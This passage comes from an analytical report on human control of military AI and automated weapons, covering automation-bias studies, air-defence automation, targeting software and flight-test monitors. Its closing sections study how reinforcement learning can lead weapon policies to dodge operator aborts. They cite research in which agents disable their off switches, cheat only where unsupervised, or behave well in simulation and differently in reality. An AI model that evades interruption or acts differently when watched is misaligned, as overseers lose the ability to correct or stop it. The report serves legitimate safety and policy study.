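These percentages count all changes of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they do not measure automation bias by themselves. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5.

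In 2025 Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias more directly than before, by counting how often participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one on AI advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

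When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent against 4.6), but this made almost no difference for the public. Operators can apparently take a system's reliability into account when told about it.

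Whether military training explains the gap is less clear. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, but people who choose West Point may differ in other ways. The public sample also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The cadets' 8.3 percent does not imply that *c* is about 92 percent for a weapon's crew. The measure excludes people who were wrong from the start and whose mistake the AI confirmed. More importantly, every participant judged the aircraft before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first and may never form a separate opinion. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, so it provides little evidence about management by exception. It does suggest that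 having the operator record a judgment before the computer shows its own would be a simple safeguard in engagements that leave enough time.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure seems to include trials in which people already had the right answer, so it is poor evidence that they distrusted the AI.

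Other research suggests that expertise may reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own work, and many of the studies that found it had used online workers with no stake in the result. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses Airbus and Boeing cockpits to argue that interfaces contribute to the bias even in highly trained pilots. Weapon crews have expertise and a great deal at stake, but less time than most of the experts in these studies.

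### Whether air-defence crews have an impossible job

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argued that air defence systems had already made human control meaningless in some situations. They catalogued 28 of these systems and examined human-machine interaction in four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Their cases include the downing of Iran Air Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (2014) and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (2020), as well as Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

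Bode and Watts write that engineers handed one task after another to the computer until the operators had changed from active controllers into passive supervisors. The operators now do little most of the time, but in a crisis they must know how the computer classifies tracks, understand what is happening in the sky and challenge a wrong label within seconds. Bode and Watts call these "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They also fear that each such system makes a reduced human role seem normal, which weakens efforts to agree on stricter international rules.

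Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators of these systems understand how the systems select targets, including their known weaknesses, understand the situation well enough, and are able to scrutinize the systems' decisions. Operators should also be able to abort. The requirements for understanding and scrutiny are sensible because an abort button is of little use to someone who has no way of knowing when to press it. They consider rigorous training necessary but doubt that it can solve the problem alone.

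They chose incidents in which something had gone wrong, so their case studies can show how supervision fails but not how often. The Iran Air case also fits their argument imperfectly, because Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of the opposite problem, in which a crew rejected correct information from the computer.

Hawley and colleagues, who worked for the US Army, nevertheless describe much the same problem, which they call a "Catch-22". The military introduces automation because it should do the job better than people, then relies on people to notice when it is wrong. They consider this nearly impossible for operators, given the limits of human attention and judgment.

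Hawley and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2005 that the Army needs automation because of the speed of modern threats, and that air defence had become "too demanding to consider any other approach". They cite Patriot's successes in automatic mode in both Gulf wars, though they call the number of fratricides unacceptable.

The twelve-missile example shows why this reply is strong. If an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the crew can fire at only six missiles in the 62 seconds available. Unless another defence stops them, the other six hit the ship, and they could kill far more people than the officer's caution would save. Bode and Watts would have to accept those losses or show that a crew could avoid them another way.

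The need to survive a mass raid is a good reason to have an automatic mode, but it is a poor reason to leave that mode on when there is only one unidentified track. The officer then has the full minute, and automatic fire gains too little to justify the added risk of hitting an airliner.

The two sides also want similar things from the operator. Hawley and colleagues define "positive human control" as a decision to shoot or not that rests on conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the computer's recommendation. They disagree with Bode and Watts mainly about what to do where such control is hard to achieve. Hawley and colleagues think better design and training can reduce the risk but not remove it. Bode and Watts would prohibit further automation that leaves operators unable to meet the three conditions.

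### What the pace of strikes on Iran does and doesn't show

The 2026 US war on Iran brought a similar dispute about planned air strikes. US forces used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

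Officers supposedly review every target, but critics worry that they have too little time and may rely too much on the software, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. When that article was published, it was unclear whether AI had played a part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

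Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds on average, but reviewers working in parallel could spend longer than that on each target. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* similarly restates a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as one every 3.6 seconds, though 20 people sharing that work would each have 72 seconds per decision. On the first day of strikes, 40 reviewers on duty at all times could have spent almost an hour on each target, and officers may have examined many of the targets before the war began. These figures don't show that the reviews were thorough, because an officer with an hour available can still approve a target in ten seconds. To find out, investigators would need records of who reviewed each target, how long they spent, what evidence they had and how often they rejected a target.

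The software's error rate is also unclear. Tech Brew reported that, in US military testing as of 2024, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts. These figures can't serve as *e* because they are old and measure recognition of objects such as trucks, not the share of proposed strikes that were against the wrong target.

An air-defence crew facing twelve missiles cannot extend its 62 seconds, but a commander planning to strike a fixed building can usually take more time. Fast software is therefore a poor reason to rush the review of a planned strike.

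## What changes when target recognition and fire decisions are learned

Aegis and Patriot classify tracks and select targets using rules that people wrote. Some newer weapons instead use a learned targeting policy, a function that engineers fit to data or train by trial and error. The policy recognizes targets, ranks them or decides when to attack. How much this changes human control depends on which steps of the engagement the policy takes over.

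### Four jobs for a learned function

Militaries most often use trained networks to recognize objects. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, and US forces use Maven to pick out objects in drone video. If an operator has to approve the target before an attack, consent and abort work much as before, except that the label on the screen comes from a trained network. In a munition without a data link, like the later V2Us, the label can trigger the dive directly.

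The directive's semi-autonomous category requires the operator to select particular targets, which fits poorly with a network that recognizes tanks in general. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation found 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered, the swarm can recognize tanks nearby but not which ones belonged to the formation, so it is unclear whether the commander's original selection covers the tanks it finds.

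A learned function can also follow an object after a person has selected it. Armies have fielded this too, although simple trackers like the Molniya's may involve no learning. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with quadcopters in June 2025, operators selected the targets on screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. The operator gives consent before the tracker takes over and can abort only while the link works.

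Computers have long assigned weapons to targets, and Aegis and Patriot do it with written rules and calculations. Newer software covers far more sensors and weapons. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers and now combines drone, satellite and acoustic data with AI analysis of live video. CSIS considers such coordinating software fielded on both sides of the war, but expects it to make decisions across the whole engagement only "eventually". People still seem to decide which drone attacks which target. They can approve each pairing of weapon and target, but an officer who approves a list of 40 pairings with one click may not have looked at any of the targets.

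The most ambitious use of learning is end-to-end control, in which a single policy would take in sensor data and output manoeuvres and, in principle, the decision to fire. Such a policy has no built-in pause between recognising a target and attacking it, so designers have to add one if they want an operator to approve the attack.

| Job | Status in late 2026 | Where consent attaches | Where an abort attaches |
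|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | Fielded | Between the label and the attack | As before, if the weapon has a link |
| Holding a track | Fielded | Before the tracker takes over | Until the link fails or the weapon is too close |
| Assigning weapons to targets | Coordinating software fielded; no clear public case of learned assignment without a person | On each pairing, or on a whole list | Before launch, then as the weapon allows |
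| Choosing actions from start to finish | Flying tested on a real fighter; weapons release only simulated; the V2U is a disputed case | Only where designers add a pause | Only through a separate control |

The consent step can also be a matter of policy. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, as Just Security reports. A new policy could remove that step without changing the drone's learned functions.

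### Rules that a crew can read

The hypothetical Aegis doctrine statement for a cruiser escorting a carrier had five true-or-false conditions, so a crew could check all 32 combinations in an afternoon before sailing.

A learned replacement might combine the same inputs using thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce a score between 0 and 1. The ship would fire if the score exceeded 0.9. The crew would know this threshold but couldn't tell from the weights which aircraft would exceed it, because the score depends on all the weights together. They could only test examples. If the inputs were images, those tests would cover very few of the possibilities, since even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 values that can vary.

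ARI treats the shift from written rules to trained models as the main difference between older automated weapons and new ones. Engineers can trace why a written rule led to a mistake, but a trained model can fail without warning and for reasons nobody can reconstruct. In one demonstration, researchers put tape on a stop sign, and an image-recognition system confidently classified it as a speed limit sign. A person would rarely make that mistake, so an operator who sees the image as well as the label has a good chance of catching it.

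Readable rules don't help much if nobody checks them against realistic cases. Patriot's written criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover a Tornado descending toward its base. Some tasks also have no good written rule. Engineers can describe a sea-skimming missile by its speed and altitude, but nobody has written comparable conditions that reliably separate a military truck from a civilian one in a photograph. Losing readable rules therefore matters most in air defence, where they already work fairly well.

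### Confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often its labels are right, so that labels scored 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An officer with calibrated scores could approve the clearest cases quickly and spend more time on the doubtful ones.

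Training a network doesn't guarantee that its scores are calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a network that distinguished vehicles from animals but gave scores too close to 0 and 1. Fitting a curve that made the scores less extreme corrected this, but engineers need labelled examples to fit such a curve, and the correction may not hold if conditions change.

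Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) list lighting, camera angle, road layout and types of vehicle among the differences that make detectors less accurate. They used generative AI to create labelled aerial images for training, which improved a standard measure of accuracy by 4 to 23 percent compared with detectors trained only on images from the original setting. The gains suggest that the original detectors had lost considerable accuracy in the new places, though extra training images might improve accuracy somewhat in any setting.

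Radar images have the same problem. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses 3,671 radar images of military vehicles from MSTAR, a standard dataset. It describes how changes in viewing angle and background can make confidence scores inaccurate and increase misclassifications. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists coping with unseen conditions and electronic jamming among the requirements for a good system.

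Better calibration doesn't restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration improved a detector's scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Oksuz and colleagues found that a detector tested on unfamiliar street scenes erred mostly by missing objects. A weapon doesn't attack what it doesn't detect, but if the operator relies on the same software to point out ambulances or people near the target, a miss leaves the operator unaware of a reason to abort.

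According to ARI, Maven's vision models were trained mainly on imagery of Afghanistan and were of little use for monitoring refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine, until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Users noticed this failure but might have missed a smaller loss of accuracy.

Confidence scores can also mislead when real targets are rarer than they were in the training data, even if every image resembles the training images. A larger share of the detections is then wrong, as with Patriot's false alarms in 2003, even though the software is just as good at telling targets from other objects.

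### When better software leads to more mistakes

A learned function can change both the system's error rate, *e*, and the operator's chance of catching an error, *c*, in the formula *e*(1 − *c*). Suppose it makes a fifth as many errors as the written rules it replaces, but operators come to trust it and check it less:

| Case (invented figures) | *e* | *c* | Mistaken engagements | Per 10,000 proposals |
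|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Learned function, familiar setting | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.18% | 18 |
| Learned function, new setting | 1% | 0.1 | 0.9% | 90 |

In familiar conditions, the learned function reduces mistakes by almost two-thirds, even though the operators have become much worse at catching them. In the new setting, the function is no worse than the old rules, but mistakes nearly double because the operators are still less vigilant. If their vigilance returned to 0.5, the mistake rate would fall back to 0.5 percent.

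On these figures, the learned function makes fewer mistakes overall as long as less than 44 percent of engagements are in unfamiliar conditions. A navy that patrols the same waters for years would probably stay below that level, but an army in the first week of a war somewhere new might not. Every weapon running the same model could also make the same mistake that week. The comparison also favors the written rules by assuming they work equally well everywhere.

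An automatic warning that conditions have changed could make operators more careful again. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* proposes detecting such changes by comparing scores with outcomes. In a war, however, people may not learn for days, if at all, whether a label was right.

### Keeping the veto outside the learned part

An interlock on the firing circuit can stop learned software from firing a weapon, as long as the software has no way to operate the interlock. The Fire Inhibit Switch on an Aegis ship, for example, would work just as well if a neural network made the fire decisions. An ordinary clock and a position check can likewise enforce fixed limits on time and area without any learned component, though an attacker could defeat the area limit by feeding the weapon a false position.

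Run-time assurance is more flexible: a simple monitor checks a complicated controller and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, built for the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. The monitor needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a measure of how far the aircraft is from each limit, and a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight.

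The monitor keeps calculating where the aircraft would go if the backup manoeuvre began now. If the aircraft would stay well within its limits, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the monitor blends the two:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

Here *λ* rises from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup has taken over. If levelling off from a dive takes 300 metres, the monitor has to start intervening more than 300 metres above the altitude floor.

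The team tested this in 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024. Pilots tried to break through a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence (a boundary on the map). The monitor kept the aircraft within all three limits. But the mathematical guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, and the aircraft exceeded its acceleration limit of 4 g by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than modeled.

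In these flights the monitor supervised a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a similar monitor to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), but only in simulation. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the Air Force tested rules that hold autonomous aircraft to limits set by users, and put an outside developer's AI agent on the X-62A in the same programme.

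Such a monitor is much harder to build for targeting, because no instrument measures whether a truck is military the way an altimeter measures altitude. A monitor for target identity would need a second recognition system, which would make its own errors and would help only if it had different information from the first. A simple monitor can still block any attack outside the approved area, after the time limit, on a track with a friendly IFF reply, or without an operator's recent consent. None of these checks would protect an ambulance inside the area if both the recognition system and the operator had mistaken it for a target.

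The monitor also needs a safe fallback action. A loitering munition can resume circling, but a ship that holds its fire against a real missile may be hit, so defaulting to "don't fire" suits attacks on ground targets better than last-ditch defence.

### The X-62A flight tests

The X-62A has also carried learned combat software. In December 2022, AI agents flew it against simulated opponents on 12 flights, according to The Aviationist (2026). In 2023, it fought the first practice dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and crewed F-16s. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

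The software learned to dogfight in billions of simulations. These simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The Air Force has kept the results of the first dogfights classified.

Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI with an independent switch, but they never had to take control, either in the dogfights or in the flights leading up to them. This is encouraging, but Kohler counts only 21 test flights. Having no takeovers in 21 flights is statistically compatible (at the usual 95 percent level) with a true rate as high as one takeover in every seven or eight flights. Even that calculation assumes the flights were all alike, and they weren't, because the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical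 software during testing.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticized the X-62A for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin (2026), which supplied the sensor. This addressed the criticism about sensors, but the T-38 was presumably not trying to deceive the agent.

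These tests are good evidence that learned software can fly a fighter close to other aircraft without crashing, but very weak evidence about weapons release, because no public account describes the AI firing a live weapon or choosing between a hostile aircraft and a friendly one. An "intercept" in these tests meant flying into position. According to The Aviationist, a new radar should allow tests of how AI agents identify and respond to threats, but with simulated missiles.

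The safety switch also returns control of the aircraft to the pilot, which is different from vetoing a shot. A pilot can see a collision coming but might get no comparable warning of a mistaken identification, and taking back the controls doesn't recall a missile. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will have nobody aboard to press a switch, so a person will need a working data link to stop one.

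### Retraining and the testing rules

Retraining on recent data from the war zone can correct for distribution shift, but it also changes what the weapon attacks and what it ignores. Retraining doesn't change the weapon's operating states, so it falls under the looser rules of Directive 3000.09. These call for "appropriate" testing and, if an approved weapon's algorithms change substantially, a new senior review.

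Retraining changes the weights, which determine what the weapon recognizes as a target, but leaves the code the same. A supplier could therefore argue that retraining doesn't change the algorithm, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. The Department could close this gap by defining a substantial change by its effect, for instance by how many test images the retrained model labels differently.

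Retraining can introduce new errors that average accuracy does not reveal. Suppose it cuts the errors on 10,000 test images from 300 to 200, but 150 of the 200 are on images that the old version got right. Operators who had learned the old version's weaknesses would be watching for the wrong mistakes, so *c* could fall even as *e* improves. Testers can find the new errors by running both versions on the same images. This is a form of regression test, which the directive no longer requires.

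*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) identifies another obstacle, which is that testing a model can take longer than developing the next version. If a supplier retrains every two weeks and testing takes eight, the approved version is already four versions old. Wood and Hamilton also note that small changes to the data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and that a flaw discovered late forces the supplier to redo every version built on top of it.

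Wood and Hamilton want to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review can run alongside development, which should uncover problems earlier. But the companies would decide whether to use the advisers, so the military would still need an independent test before fielding.

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that suppliers cannot materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from updating a fielded targeting model without telling the government. The memorandum also orders officials to submit standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days, by October 3. It defines robustness as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions", where learned recognition tends to be weakest.

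### Certification before a contract

ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for a military AI system. It argues that the choice of training data and test conditions largely determines how well people can oversee a system, and is hard to reverse after fielding. Suppliers would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Each system would come with a "model card" that lists its training data, the gaps in that data, the conditions in which testers validated the system, its known failures and its unsuitable uses. Officers could have learned from such a card not to rely on Maven's early vision models in Ukraine.

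Certifying these systems raises some practical objections. A company without a contract may have no access to classified imagery, so it could certify its system only for conditions that matter less. Small firms may not be able to afford the process. A card that describes one version may be out of date after the next retraining. Engineers often can't explain an individual decision by a large network, so a strict explainability standard could exclude most modern recognition systems, and a lax one would just add paperwork. A certificate would be more useful if it specified a range of conditions and a fixed set of tests that every later version had to pass.

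ARI also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defences. It cites research, some of it on drivers of automated cars, suggesting that people need about three seconds to gain a minimal grasp of a situation and keep learning until about seven. But ARI also writes that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, which weakens its case for five seconds. Because of the exclusions, the rule would mostly apply to weapons such as loitering munitions, whose operators can often take longer than five seconds anyway.

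### Whether command software is a weapon

The categories in Directive 3000.09 depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). CSIS builds on this to argue that command software selects and engages targets in the directive's sense if it combines sensor data, picks a target and orders a strike without a person, however simple the munition is.

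Suppose command software picks a truck and sends its coordinates to an ordinary guided bomb. An official who reviews only the bomb sees a weapon that flies to given coordinates, and does not review the software's choice of the truck. The scope of the Department of Defense directive specifically includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but does not mention command software.

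The existing definitions may already cover this case. The DoD Dictionary has long defined a weapon system as one or more weapons and the related equipment they need. Under that definition, the software and the bomb could count as a single weapon system, which would be autonomous because no operator selected the truck. A clarifying sentence would then be enough. Just Security also recommends an update rather than an overhaul, and says the Pentagon should specify how the directive applies to AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

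The CSIS proposal is also unclear about which software it covers. Its formal definition includes only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Elsewhere it includes any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might extend to software that sorts intelligence reports. Under this broader wording, reviewers would have more systems to examine and less time for the dangerous ones. Under the narrower definition, Maven would not count as autonomous as long as an officer has to approve each target, so the proposed change would not address hasty approvals.

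*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) instead proposes specifying which of a system's functions are autonomous and within what limits. It would allow more latitude for classifying sensor data, but require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. This avoids the argument over what counts as a weapon, but the Tornado shootdown showed that classification can be just as dangerous as engagement.

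## Whether training can make a policy resist or avoid an abort

An abort can fail because the operator misses a mistake or because the data link is down. Training a policy by trial and error may also favour behaviour that makes aborts rarer. A munition that dives slightly earlier than necessary is a much more likely result than a drone that turns on its operator, which is what people usually picture.

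### How a reward can make aborts rarer

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward that scores the results. The agent's policy determines what it does in each situation. Over many runs, a learning rule adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more common. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) compares this to operant conditioning, in which rewards reinforce some behaviour and penalties discourage the rest.

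The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In one example, a drone earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery.

Take an invented loitering munition whose policy controls the approach and the moment of the dive. In training, it earns 1 point for each target it destroys and 0 for an attack that a simulated operator aborts. Out of every 100 attacks, 10 are on the wrong target, and every attack that the operator doesn't abort succeeds. The policy can approach slowly, which gives the operator time to look, or dive early:

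| Per 100 attacks | Slow approach | Early dive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets aborted | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct targets aborted | 6 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Wrong targets hit | 1 | 8 |
| Reward at 1 point per hit | 85 | 97 |
| Reward if a wrong hit costs 10 points | 74 | 9 |

If every hit earns 1 point, training pushes the policy toward the early dive, even though diving early hits eight times as many wrong targets. The policy can learn this without representing the operator or aiming to disobey, because early dives end in a scored hit more often. Training could favor flying low behind a hill, where the link is weak, for the same reason.

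Designers can fix the problem in this example by penalizing hits on wrong targets. Even a one-point penalty would make the slow approach score higher, with 83 points against 81 for the early dive. This is easy in a simulator, which holds the true identity of every target, but harder with combat records, because the army may not know which hits were mistakes. To check for the problem, testers could train one copy of the policy with simulated aborts and one without, then compare how much time each leaves the operator before impact.

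Rewarding aborts is riskier. If an aborted attack earned 2 points, the policy would gain by diving at ambulances, because operators would surely abort those attacks. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests a more careful version in a gridworld, a simulated board where an agent moves between squares. An agent that accepts a shutdown signal receives the reward it could have expected from rejecting the signal, plus a bonus. It ignores rewards from later steps, so it should have no reason to provoke a shutdown in advance. These agents accepted shutdown in 89 percent of runs and continued to their goal in the rest. No army would accept a weapon that ignored one abort in nine, which is a good reason to put the abort in a separate interlock rather than rely on training.

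### The off-switch game

A better-designed agent might have a reason to accept an abort. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It can do one of three things:

- Act at once and bypass the human. This is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* weighted by the robot's probabilities.
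- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer to the human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off.

A perfect overseer allows the action only when *U* is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never worse than acting or stopping, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, deferring is strictly better than acting or stopping.

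For example, let an attack be worth 1 if the target is correct and −10 if it is wrong. If the robot puts the chance of a wrong target at 10 percent, the values are:

acting = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

deferring = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

If the chance is 1 percent, acting is worth 0.89 and deferring 0.99, so asking the human gains 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game doesn't penalize waiting, but in combat a delay can let the target escape or attack first. A delay penalty of 0.2 would reduce the value of deferring to 0.79 and make acting the better choice.

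| | 10% chance of a wrong target | 1% chance of a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.1 | 0.89 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a delay cost of 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| Defer to an overseer who errs one time in ten, with no delay cost | 0.71 | 0.88 |

If the overseer never makes mistakes, deferring is better than acting whenever the expected harm from hitting a wrong target is greater than the expected harm from delay. Delay does little harm when a loitering munition can keep circling. A ship under missile attack could be destroyed during the delay, so a robot that fires without waiting for approval isn't necessarily malfunctioning. A captain who activates Auto-Special before a raid has made much the same calculation.

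The robot's calculation depends on its own estimate of the risk. If it estimates a 1 percent chance of a wrong target when the true figure is 10 percent, it will act rather than accept a delay penalty of 0.2. Its attacks will then be worth −0.1 on average, when deferring would have been worth 0.7. Recognition networks can be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, so such a robot might stop deferring when it most needs an overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything.

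The case for deferring is also weaker when the overseer makes mistakes. In the 1 percent case, an overseer who makes the wrong choice more than about 9 percent of the time is worse than none, even if waiting does no harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They model human error as most likely when little is at stake. This understates the risk of error by air-defence crews, who have mistaken an airliner and friendly jets for attackers.

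Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, note that people under time pressure may choose at random. A random choice gives the robot no information about whether the attack is a good idea, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. An officer with five seconds for each of twelve missiles may not choose much better than at random. Benavoli and colleagues also replace the robot's assumed beliefs with machine-learning models that learn from a person's choices. They again find that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

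A weapon policy that earns points for destroyed targets has no uncertainty about its goal, because its reward is fixed, and an abort can only take points away. Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that if a capable agent treats its goal as settled and assigns no corrective value to being overridden, anything that makes an override less likely helps it reach that goal. Clark acknowledges that this shows the agent has an incentive, not that it will act on it. The incentive matters only if training or planning can find behaviour that exploits it.

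### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Some learning rules never learn to avoid interruptions, because interruptions don't affect what they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, illustrates the problem with other rules using a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it inside. An average trip outside therefore earns only 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. The designers chose the right reward and the operator had good reason to step in, but the interruptions still changed what the robot learned.

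Whether this happens depends on how the learning rule estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard rules, both add the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next step:

Q-learning: reward + *γ* × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a munition starts an approach that should end in a dive worth 1, but in half the training runs an operator forces it to circle instead, which is worth 0. Ignoring the discount factor *γ*, which makes later rewards count for less, Q-learning values the approach at 1 because a dive is still the best next action. Sarsa values it at 0.5. If another route is worth 0.8 and operators can't interrupt it, Sarsa will steer the munition onto that route, while Q-learning will keep it on the original approach.

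Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run the agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa isn't, but it becomes so with a small change that makes its update rule use the action the policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl, 2017) proposes another method, which connects the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation during an interruption. The agent keeps earning reward there, so it has nothing to gain by disabling the off switch.

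The theorem relies on assumptions that weapons don't meet. It requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A simulator can reset a munition after each attack, but training can't cover every possible camera image. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers chose the right reward, so the theorem doesn't help if attacks on wrong targets are rewarded as successes.

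Another condition is that the stop button must sometimes fail during training, because if it always worked, the agent might never explore what happens when it carries on. The failures have to become rarer over time, but under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its constant set to 1, the button would still fail on about 7 percent of presses after a million steps. Such failures are harmless in a simulator but unacceptable with live weapons.

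Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts a policy directly according to the total reward it earns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that it does not extend to one such method, evolution strategies. They tested four learning rules in three small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal.

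In the second, the agent chose between a real task and a simulated one, and could earn an extra point in either by exploiting a flaw in the reward. When the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw.

| Learning rule | Disables its off switch? | Behaviour under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Cheats openly, and the supervisor aborts the task |
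| Sarsa, using the policy's own next action | No | Same as Q-learning |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | Yes | Chooses the simulated task, which has no supervisor, and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Behaves well in simulation and cheats in reality |

In the second world, each rule gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. A weapon policy with the behaviour in the last row could pass its simulator tests and then attack differently in the field. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's open cheating is preferable, despite earning less reward, because it shows the overseer that something is wrong with the reward. These results show that ordinary training can produce such behaviour, but the worlds are too small to show how often it would arise in a weapon.

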